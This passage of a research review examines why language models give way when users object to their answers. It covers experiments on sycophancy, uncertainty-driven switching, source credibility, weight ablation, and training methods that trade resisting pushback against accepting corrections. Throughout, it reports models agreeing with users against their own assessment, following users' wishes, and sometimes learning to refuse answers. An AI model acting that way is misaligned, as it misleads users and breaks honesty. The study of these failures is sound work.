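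The stranger's influence also rose, from −0.04 to 0.66 with BayesSFT and to 0.29 with BayesDPO. After BayesSFT, the model hardly favoured the user over a stranger, but it deferred to both. With five sampled answers per question, BayesSFT raised the full effect of the user's opinion, compared with no opinion, from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34. Equal treatment of users and strangers is therefore a poor sign that a model is weighing opinions sensibly.

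### How sure was the model to begin with?

People give way more readily when they are unsure, and Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models do too. Their method, called MUSE, has a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times with some randomness, 100 times for most models and 50 for GPT-5.4. If *p* is the share of answers that went to each option, the model's uncertainty is the entropy

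*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly between two options.

In the second step, the model chooses from four options, one of them correct. Guo and colleagues then present a fifth option, which is always wrong, in a new message and have the model choose between that option and its first answer. They count how often the model switches, whether or not its first answer was right.

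| Model and subject | Switched when *H* = 0 | Switched when *H* > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medical diagnosis | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |

Nearly all the models switched more when they were unsure, though by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 answered 300 economics questions and was unsure of only about a tenth of them, so its figure of 21.9 per cent comes from roughly 30 questions.

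Guo and colleagues call switching at *H* = 0 "pure sycophancy" and switching at higher values "uncertainty-driven conformity". They draw on a distinction in social psychology between people who conform to keep the peace and people who conform because they think others know better. If the labels are right, approval-seeking explains most of GPT-5.4's switching on economics questions. About nine in ten of those questions had *H* = 0, and at these rates they accounted for about seven in ten of its switches.

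But the labels depend on the assumption that a model which always gives the same answer would abandon it only to please someone. The wording of the main test makes this doubtful, because the message contains only "Consider this alternative option" and a request for a fresh decision. Nobody claims that the new option is right, so there is no opinion to agree with. Some switches may be ordinary reconsideration, of the kind Huang and Zhang measured when they asked models to answer again without any objection. Others may reflect a guess that whoever added the option late had a reason.

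Two of Guo and colleagues' own experiments also count against the assumption. In the first, they offered the model the wrong option it had chosen most often in its earlier answers, and it switched more often even when *H* was 0. A user who suggests an absurd answer presumably wants agreement as much as one who suggests a reasonable answer, so pleasing the user doesn't obviously explain the difference. A model that estimated how likely the new option was to be right would behave this way.

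The second experiment varied who suggested the new option. The message either used the neutral wording, attributed the option to the user ("I believe the correct answer is"), or attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more with each step from neutral wording to user to expert. For Mistral and Qwen, this raised the switching rate at *H* = 0, while for GPT-5.4 it mainly changed how switching rose with uncertainty. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the user's perceived expertise, but in the expert version the user is passing on someone else's opinion. Deferring to a panel of economists on an economics question is hard to call flattery.

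Even if a model gives the same answer every time, some evidence could still justify changing it. An alternative with a 1 per cent chance of appearing each time has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 answers. And someone who is 99 per cent sure of an answer should still change their mind if they see evidence that is 200 times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right.

Switching under uncertainty is also ambiguous, because a model inclined to please users may switch more readily when it has no firm answer to give up. MUSE shows that uncertainty affects how often models give way, which approval-seeking alone wouldn't predict, but it doesn't separate switches that please the user from switches that treat the claim as evidence. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing models before and after the training that makes them assistants, which would test more directly whether that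 training causes the switches at *H* = 0.

### The same false claim from different people

Shapira and colleagues kept the claim fixed and changed who made it. They used multiple-choice questions that four leading models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, choosing the one another model rated most likely so that it would be tempting. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, to "someone else" the user had asked, to an expert, to a reference work such as a textbook, or to several independent sources.

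All of these sources changed some of the models' answers. Sources that seemed credible did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than the unnamed other person. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, the models that changed their answers mostly followed the source. These results are hard to explain if models give way mainly to please the user, since siding with a professor means telling the user they are wrong.

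A tool that looked up the answer was especially persuasive. But for most of the models, a user who merely reported the tool's result was nearly as persuasive. The models seem to have responded more to the kind of evidence than to whether it came directly from the tool or through the user. They also couldn't check that the user had really used the tool.

In another test, the sentence came from a source with a stated record of being right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. On a question with ten options, if a source's mistakes are spread evenly, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the suggested option against any other by 2.25, 9 or 81, respectively. A model that thought its own answer 20 times as likely as the suggested one should therefore switch only for the 90 per cent source. If that source's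 mistakes all fell on the most tempting wrong option, its endorsement of that option would multiply the odds by only 9, and the model should keep its answer.

Some of the models' errors may therefore have been reasonable responses to misleading evidence. Shapira and colleagues do not say exactly how far each model should have moved toward the user's answer. They argue that models give users too much weight, based on clear examples in which someone offers no support for a plainly false answer.

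### Hiding the reply from the user

A user both makes claims and reads the answer. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the reply and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both versions.

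To check whether the models had ignored the instructions about who was reading, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also had the models choose between points earned only if the user saw the reply and a fixed number of points earned regardless. These checks showed that the models could identify the recipient and used that information when it affected their points.

This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing to win over a particular reader, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing. If training rewarded agreement often enough, a model might learn to favour users' claims and keep doing so even when no user is watching. Users' approval in training would then explain why the model gives their claims too much weight, even though it isn't seeking approval in any given reply.

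### Do the two kinds of deference share a cause?

If deferring to users is part of a general readiness to accept new information, models that defer more should also accept new information more readily. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern. They added questions that the models had answered wrongly and had a user or a reliable source suggest the right answer, so that half of all the suggestions would help and half would do harm.

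| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected nearly three quarters of the suggestions from reliable sources, many of which were right, so its much lower rate of following users isn't enough to show that it is the better model. For both models, the user was about four fifths as persuasive as the reliable source, so neither model distinguished sharply between them.

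Models might differ this way because some are less likely to change their first answers. To allow for that, the researchers instructed the same models to be less agreeable with users. The instructions mentioned only users, but they also made the models less likely to follow reliable sources. This decline was closely correlated with the decline in agreeing with users (0.87 for the leading models).

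They then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using 512 examples in which a model had given way to a user, they estimated how much less likely each reply would become if a given weight (a single parameter) were zero. For a weight *w*, the estimate is

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero.

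On new questions worded like the original examples, the share of the time Llama gave way fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen's score on one broad knowledge test fell from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent.

None of the 512 examples involved an expert or a textbook, but the models also became less responsive to experts and textbooks. The table gives the average change in log odds in the direction each claim supported.

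| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| User doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 | 1.32 | 11.71 | 7.63 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

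In Llama, removing the weights reduced deference to useful corrections from reliable sources more than deference to harmful suggestions from users. The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. Of the weights this search picked out, 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen were the same as in the original search. The overlap was 85 and 70 per cent when they repeated the original search with new examples, and about 1 per cent for a search based on recalling facts. So the two kinds of deference share some weights, but far from all.

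The rows about doubt, like Tran's bare challenge, come closest to a user saying they don't remember something. Removing the weights reduced Llama's response to doubt by only 11 to 17 per cent, compared with 35 to 53 per cent for named answers, even though half of the 512 examples involved doubt. The evidence for a shared cause in Llama is therefore much weaker for objections that name no alternative. In Qwen, the reductions were similar for both.

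The words "I don't think that's correct" divided Llama's odds on a right answer by about 28 (a shift of 3.33). By the earlier calculation, a missing memory should divide the odds by 2.4 if it comes from an ordinary viewer and by 19 if it comes from a devoted fan, so the small model gave a bare doubt more weight than either deserves. It also moved much less when its answer was wrong (1.59, or a factor of about 5), while a user would want it to move more.

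### Signs that pleasing the user still matters

Atwell and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both found that models shift more toward a user's view than toward that of an otherwise similar third party. Some of this difference may be reasonable in Shapira and colleagues' prompts, because "someone else" is an unknown person whose opinion is reported second-hand, while the user may have a lecture or a textbook in mind. That justification hardly applies to Atwell and colleagues' experiment, where the user and the stranger give the same reason. *SWAY* (2026) cites further experiments in which sycophancy was higher for statements than for questions, and higher again when the user wrote in the first person.

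Giving way to a user's stated wish is better evidence that a model is pleasing the user, because wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. When Shapira and colleagues had users say things like "I really want the answer to be" a particular wrong option, Llama gave way in 57.7 per cent of cases and Qwen in 73.6 per cent. Those rates are at least as high as when users said they believed the option was right. A model that follows hopes as readily as beliefs isn't usefully weighing evidence. It may be pleasing the user, or it may favour any answer the prompt mentions. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced these rates too, to 38.7 per cent for Llama and 36.0 per cent for Qwen.

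A model that weighs evidence should also respond to expertise, but *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that users' stated level of expertise had no influence on the models it tested. In the later experiments, experts cited by the user did sway models. If this difference holds up, models may give too little weight to a user who says "I've seen A thirty times."

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models and concludes that they detect a user's error but agree anyway. It examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Many of the heads that mattered most when a model judged whether a statement was false also mattered most when a user pressed a false belief on it. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts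 stayed about the same (69 and 70 per cent).

Tran's finding that a small model adopted answers it rated as very probably false points the same way. If a model had updated on the user's claim, we would expect its assessment of that claim to change too. But a model that agrees against its own assessment may not be seeking approval. It could generally tend to repeat what its context asserts, whoever asserts it, and Pandey's comparison of users' false beliefs with isolated statements doesn't separate these two explanations.

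*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from "genuine agreement", in which the user is right and the model gives the same answer, and shows that each can be strengthened or weakened independently. In one of its examples, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees. The model would normally give that answer anyway, so it has learned nothing from the user. An intervention that removes sycophantic agreement could therefore preserve genuine agreement but still destroy the model's ability to accept corrections.

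The user's approval may matter more when there is no fact to settle. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained classifiers to recognise sycophancy from a model's internal activity. In Gemma-3-12B, a classifier trained on factual disputes also worked well on disputes about opinions, scoring 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Shapira and colleagues also studied, the equivalent classifier scored only 0.61. Shapira and colleagues found that removing their 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive validation. An explanation of why models give way in disputes about films may therefore not explain why they compliment a user's poem.

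A third explanation is that models accept what a user takes for granted to get on with a task. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief follows the user's when the user supplies no new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log odds. In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 28. When users assigned a task that presupposed the claim, the scores rose to 19 and 70, even though the test kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. The evidence and the user's wish for agreement could have stayed the same, so a readiness to accept premises is a natural explanation.

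Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could also score well. Their test excludes prompts that contain new evidence, and "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene" is new evidence. A score near zero therefore shows that a model isn't swayed by users' bare opinions, but it doesn't show how the model treats a user's firsthand account.

### What each explanation predicts for a missing memory

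For factual disputes, experiments on leading models favour the explanation that they treat the user's claim as evidence. These models follow experts over users, take a source's track record into account, and behave much the same when the user can't see the reply. Seeking approval is still a plausible reason why models give users' claims too much weight, and small models can be strongly swayed by users' opinions and wishes. Nobody has yet run these comparisons with a user who reports not remembering something, but the two explanations predict different results.

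| Change to the conversation | If the model seeks the user's approval | If the model treats the memory as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user has seen A thirty times instead of once | Little difference | A much larger fall in confidence |
| The user's sister saw A and doesn't remember the scene | A smaller fall | About the same fall, if the model trusts the user's account of her |
| Only a grader will see the reply | A smaller fall | The same fall |
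| The user repeats the objection more angrily | A further fall | Hardly any further fall |

A habit left over from training would produce the same results as approval-seeking on most rows, but the fall would stay the same when only a grader sees the reply. A model can also treat the memory as evidence but adjust by the wrong amount, as Llama did with bare doubt. Such a model might correctly lower its confidence more for the devoted fan than for the casual viewer, but still abandon A for both.

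Another way to tell the two explanations apart is to change what the user wants. Usually, a user who objects to A both gives the model evidence against A and seems to want it to back down, so both explanations predict that it will. Suppose the user says instead, "I don't remember that scene, but I hope you're right, because I've just bought A." The missing memory is still as much evidence against A as before, but the user now wants A to be right. A model that weighs evidence should become less confident in A, while one that seeks approval should stay confident.

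## Does training a model to resist pushback make it ignore good corrections?

A model trained to resist pushback might learn to tell good objections from bad ones, or it might just become less willing to change its answers. In experiments with small models, training only on examples where the user is wrong has often had the second effect. But some methods have made models better at both rejecting wrong claims and accepting right ones.

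### Pressure and reference notes

Ma and colleagues measured caving and correction separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then received a second message. If its answer was right, the message pressured it with a wrong answer ("I think the answer is...") and the question "Are you sure?" If its answer was wrong, the message was a reference note supporting the right one. In a third version, the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim.

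The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and places (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra (AQuA). The table shows averages across the four sets before any training.

| Model | Cave rate under pressure | Correction rate, reference note | Correction rate, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
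| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Results differ widely between the question sets, which the averages don't show. On the true-or-false claims, Llama-3.1 gave up 91 per cent of its right answers and corrected 80 per cent of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, switching from a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, so these figures may show little more than a tendency to change answers.

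All four models corrected fewer errors on average when the note seemed to come from the user. It is reasonable to trust such a note somewhat less, because a reference note suggests that somebody published the text, while "I think" suggests that the user may be wrong. But the notes for the algebra problems were worked solutions, which a model can check line by line whoever wrote them. All four models still accepted fewer of these from the user.

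This matters for users who are right but have no document, because they can only make the kind of claim the models discounted. A user who rewatched film A on Sunday and didn't find the scene also gives the model less to check than these notes did. If a model discounts a sound algebra solution because a user wrote it, it may well discount a user's honest report of what they watched too.

### Training against pressure, for evidence, and for both

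Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to give the better one. One set of pairs was for training a model to keep a right answer under pressure, a second was for training it to accept the reference notes, and a third combined the two. For Llama-3.1, the sets had 336, 875 and 1,211 pairs.

The results for Llama-3.1 on true-or-false claims show what can go wrong. The figures are changes in percentage points on new questions.

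| Training | Cave rate | Correction rate, reference note | Correction rate, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| For evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure reduced caving, but it reduced useful corrections by much more. On a separate set of questions, the untrained model gave up 91.2 per cent of its right answers, and it accepted 79.9 per cent of corrections from notes and 56.4 per cent from users' claims. If its rates would have been similar on the new questions, the trained model still gave up about 58 per cent of its right answers, while accepting about 26 per cent of the notes and about 8 per cent of the same notes when they came from users.

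Training on both kinds of example avoided this. It kept most of the reduction in caving, and both correction rates rose slightly.

Across all models and question sets, training against pressure reduced caving in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those at least one correction rate fell. Joint training improved one measure and worsened another in seven of 16 cases. These counts include very small declines. For example, Llama-3.1 counts as a trade-off on the misconception questions because its correction rate for users' claims fell by 3 points, about two answers in a test of 120 questions.

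There were exceptions. On questions about little-known people and places, training Llama-3.1 only against pressure cut its cave rate by 41.9 points and raised both correction rates by about 10. The same kind of training made Qwen3, which caved least to begin with, cave more on all four question sets. When Ma and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 to imitate only the better reply in each pair, caving fell on three of the four. So the first result reflects the training method more than any necessary conflict between resisting pressure and accepting corrections.

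*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) found that the effect of training depended on the starting model in counselling chatbots too. Training a model not to give in to clients changed little, because it almost never gave in anyway. Training it not to confront them made it more sympathetic but less persistent in pursuing the session's goal.

### Shared components

Ma and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why the two behaviours so often changed together. For each neuron and attention head, they estimated how far its response to a message shifted the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one. They made separate estimates for pressure and for reference notes.

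On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most important for caving were also among the 50 most important for accepting notes, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would rarely share a neuron. Of the top 50 attention heads, 26 to 35 overlapped. Pressure and notes also changed the models' overall internal activity in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

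These results agree with Shapira and colleagues' finding that deferring to users and deferring to reliable sources use some of the same weights. But some overlap was to be expected, because Ma and colleagues compared each message with a conversation that had no second message. Components that handle any second message, or that replace one answer with another, would appear on both lists.

They also tried to separate the behaviours by steering the models along a direction of internal activity for each one. They counted a setting as successful if caving didn't increase and both correction rates rose. Removing the part the two directions shared raised the number of successful settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1, the cave rate fell by 9.4 points and the correction rates rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. On 120 questions, that means the model gave up about five fewer right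 answers and corrected about three more errors on one measure and one more on the other. With 36 settings and so few questions, some would probably have succeeded by luck.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, introduced a method called SMART that trains the reasoning a model does before it replies. First, the model explores many lines of reasoning about a question and the user's message. It tries more branches at points where it is unsure how to continue. Each step earns a reward for reducing the model's uncertainty about the answer:

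reward for a step = *H* before the step − *H* after the step

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's answers, the same measure of uncertainty that Guo and colleagues used. If a step of reasoning takes the model from an even split between films A and B to 90 per cent for A, *H* falls from 1 to about 0.47, so the reward for that step is 0.53. A step that made the model confidently wrong would also reduce *H*, so SMART adds a separate reward when the final answer is right. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded lines of reasoning more likely.

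Beigi and colleagues tested for over-correction with 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer and added "I am not sure". For two of the models, the table shows how often they accepted the right answer and how accurate they were when the user suggested a wrong one.

| Method | Accuracy, user wrong (Mistral) | Accuracy, user wrong (Qwen2.5) | Accepted right answer (Mistral) | Accepted right answer (Qwen2.5) |
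|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 9.3% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Training on anti-sycophancy examples | 23.8% | 21.6% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reward for right final answers only | 31.4% | 37.0% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 50.3% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Anti-sycophancy examples taught models to disagree with users who were wrong, but the trained models also rejected most correct suggestions. Llama 2 accepted 35.2 per cent of correct suggestions after this training and 72.1 per cent after SMART. Models told to think step by step accepted most correct suggestions, but they were almost always wrong when the user was wrong.

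For Mistral and Qwen2.5, SMART did better than the other methods in the table in both situations. Llama 2 accepted slightly more right suggestions with the step-by-step instruction (75.2 per cent) than with SMART, but it was far more accurate with SMART when the user was wrong. SMART achieved these results even though all its training problems involved users who were wrong or who challenged a right answer. This suggests that a model can learn from one-sided data to assess a claim if the training rewards good reasoning and not just disagreement.

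Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the untrained models accepted correct suggestions, so it isn't clear how much the anti-sycophancy examples reduced acceptance or whether SMART reduced it at all. The models they tested also date from 2023 (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and 2024 (Qwen2.5), and each has about 7 billion parameters. Many newer models already learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so SMART might improve them less.

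### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on debates in which the other speaker was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Two small models argued about trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several alternative replies and continued the debate from each one. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models to favour the higher-scoring of two alternatives, with equal numbers of examples for resisting and accepting persuasion.

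Researchers compared persuasion-balanced training, which teaches a model both to resist and to accept persuasion, with training only to resist and training only to accept. In their main test, the model was pushed to abandon a right answer in half the conversations and offered the right answer in place of a wrong one in the other half.

| Model and training | Kept right answers | Accepted right corrections | Overall |
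|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training made both Llama models better at keeping right answers under pushback and at accepting right corrections. A third model, Mistral-7B, kept about twice as many right answers as before but accepted slightly fewer right corrections (59.2 per cent, down from 65.6 per cent).

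The trained 8B model seems to have learned to compare answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could correctly predict about 96 per cent of the time whether it would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

Comparing answers works well when the model already has the relevant knowledge, as it often does in trivia. It works less well when the user knows something the model doesn't, such as that a café closed this morning, because the model would give the true answer a low probability. The debaters were language models, so the training didn't teach a model to give more weight to someone who had witnessed an event. And a user who says only "I don't remember that scene" offers no alternative for the model to compare with film A.

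A later method had less even results. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) sent models three consecutive messages arguing for an answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either only on examples of refuting wrong arguments or also on examples of accepting right ones. The questions covered difficult academic knowledge and safety, and each safety question had one safe answer.

| Questions | Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
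|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge | Refuting only | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Knowledge | Refuting and accepting | 73.5% | 89.4% |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety | Refuting only | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety | Refuting and accepting | 14.0% | 70.3% |

On safety questions, the combined training nearly eliminated the trade-off. On knowledge questions, the model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers, probably because right answers to academic questions don't share features that a model can learn to recognise, as safe answers do. The model answered only about 38 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly to begin with, so it often couldn't reliably tell which side of an argument was right.

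Larger models aren't automatically better balanced. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the strongest model Tan and colleagues tested. It gave up 51 per cent of its right answers on knowledge questions, but accepted only 26 per cent of valid corrections on safety questions.

### Is the trade-off fundamental?

If a model can't tell good objections from bad ones, training it to change its answers less often will make it keep more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. To reject more bad objections while accepting more good ones, it has to get better at telling them apart, and balanced training shows that this is possible.

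Balanced training raised the overall score by about 18 points for the 8B model and 17 for the 70B one, so small size isn't the main obstacle. Short replies probably make the trade-off worse, because Lee found that giving models room to reason raised the correction rate far more than the cave rate. But the SMART experiments with a step-by-step instruction show that extra reasoning doesn't help if the model uses it to justify whatever the user said.

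Crude training data is a larger part of the problem. If every user in the data is wrong, a model can do well by learning to reject whatever users say. The reverse also happens. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems in which users always gave the right answer learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

Training data can also fail to teach a model which sources to trust. A small-scale experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) rewarded a model equally for following hints from an informative source and a useless one. The model learned to follow both, although it followed the informative source more. There may have been a similar flaw in the training by Atwell and colleagues, which made a small model fairer between strangers and users but also more deferential to strangers.

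Ma and colleagues' joint training has a similar weakness. The pressure messages always favoured a wrong answer and the reference notes always favoured the right one, so a model could succeed by following anything labelled as a reference note, without learning to judge its content. This shortcut would have failed if the training had included some wrong notes and some users who were right.

Even an ideally trained assistant would make some errors when users report no memory of something, because users who are right and users who are wrong often say the same thing. Suppose an assistant names film A in 100 conversations and is right in 90. The users have all seen A and, as in the earlier examples, have a 0.6 chance of remembering a scene that is in it and a 0.05 chance of falsely remembering one that isn't. About 36 users will then fail to remember a scene that is in A, and about 9.5 will correctly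 have no memory of one that isn't. If they all say "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene", an assistant that always gives way loses 36 right answers to get rid of 9.5 wrong ones, while one that never gives way keeps both the right and the wrong answers. No training can teach the assistant to tell these users apart by their words alone, but it can teach the assistant to use further details, such as how often or how recently they saw the film.

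The evidence so far suggests a trade-off between resisting pushback and accepting good corrections. Better training can reduce it, but a smaller trade-off would remain because users don't always say enough for a model to tell whether they're right. None of these training experiments used a leading assistant. Shapira and colleagues tested leading models, but only by instructing them to be less agreeable, which also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

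### What a fair test must report

A program that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect score on a test in which every user is wrong. Suppose this program and a model each start with 70 right answers out of 100, and when users object, the model caves on 10 per cent of its right answers and corrects 60 per cent of its wrong ones. The program has the lower cave rate, but if users object to every answer, it finishes with 70 right answers and the model finishes with 81.

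In a separate test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, an opponent argued for false claims. The 70B model adopted 15 per cent of them when trained only to resist, 23 per cent after balanced training and 61 per cent with neither kind of training. The resist-only model would have ranked first on that test alone, although it accepted only 14 per cent of accurate corrections.

One-sided tests can also miss a drop in agreement with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) had users state both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering Llama-3-8B against sycophancy cut its agreement by 89 per cent on topics where it had agreed with both sides, but also cut its agreement with established facts by 14 per cent. A test that used only the false statements would have missed the 14 per cent drop, because the model rarely agreed with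 those statements even before steering.

Some recent work still scores only the harmful changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer from correcting a wrong one, but focuses on the first because correcting an error isn't clearly a fault. That is sensible for measuring harm, but a model that had only become more stubborn would seem to have improved.

A fair test needs several figures besides the cave rate.

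| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Correction rate and starting accuracy | A stubborn model looks reliable |
| Changes after a neutral request to answer again | Random changes look like responses to the user |
| Refusals and uncertain answers | A model that stops answering appears to resist pressure |
| Results on the same questions before and after training | The two cave rates may cover different questions, because training changes which answers are right at first |
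| Results for the same evidence from a user and from a document | Distrust of users goes unnoticed |
| Results for good and bad evidence on both sides | A model can score well by trusting a label |

After "Are you sure?", the accuracy of the 70B model trained only to resist pushback fell by just 0.4 points, compared with 33 for the untrained model. But its initial accuracy was 44 per cent, compared with the untrained model's 73, partly because some versions of it had learned to refuse to answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) handles this problem by tracking every change between right, wrong and uncertain answers.

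A test that includes misleading evidence shouldn't treat a model as sycophantic for following a source with a strong record, because that would again reward stubbornness. When a user doesn't remember something, the test should also record changes in the model's confidence.

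## What should an assistant do with a correction it cannot check?

Even an assistant that judges objections well will meet users whose memories it can't check and who say too little to settle the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on how their models should handle disagreement. The guidance rules out some replies but doesn't specify how much weight a model should give to a user not remembering something.

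### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version instructs them not to change their stance "solely to agree with the user", and not to let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question (OpenAI, 2025). Both rules concern agreement without evidence. A user who has watched film A and doesn't remember the scene has supplied some evidence, so a model can become less confident in A without breaking either rule.

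OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity is still a default, and that models shouldn't adopt a view just because they think the user wants to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

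An example in the 2025 version has the same weakness when applied to missing memories. A user doubts that the Earth is round because the horizon looks flat. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the model agrees that it looks flat, explains that it would also look flat from the ground on a round Earth, and mentions better evidence, such as ships whose hulls disappear before their masts. The flat horizon is no evidence either way, but a viewer's missing memory usually counts somewhat against A, so a reply that only explained the missing memory away would give too little weight to an attentive viewer's report.

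In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best across all of them. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, most of the users who didn't remember the scene had forgotten a scene that was in A, so the best single reply is to keep A as the answer but admit some doubt.

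OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 10, 8, 0, −3 and −15 points, which are invented figures. An assistant with a credence of *p* in its answer can then expect

- 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) from a confident answer
- 8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from a hedged one

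The confident answer is best when *p* is above about 0.86, the hedged answer is best between about 0.27 and 0.86, and no answer is best below that. An ordinary viewer's failure to remember lowers a credence of 0.90 to 0.79, so the assistant should change "It's A" to "I think it's A". If the penalty for confident mistakes were heavier, hedging would be best at even higher credences.

### From the objection to a reply

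An assistant could work through the objection in six steps.

1. Identify the claim in dispute. When a user says "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene", the assistant should normally accept both statements and question only what they imply about the film.
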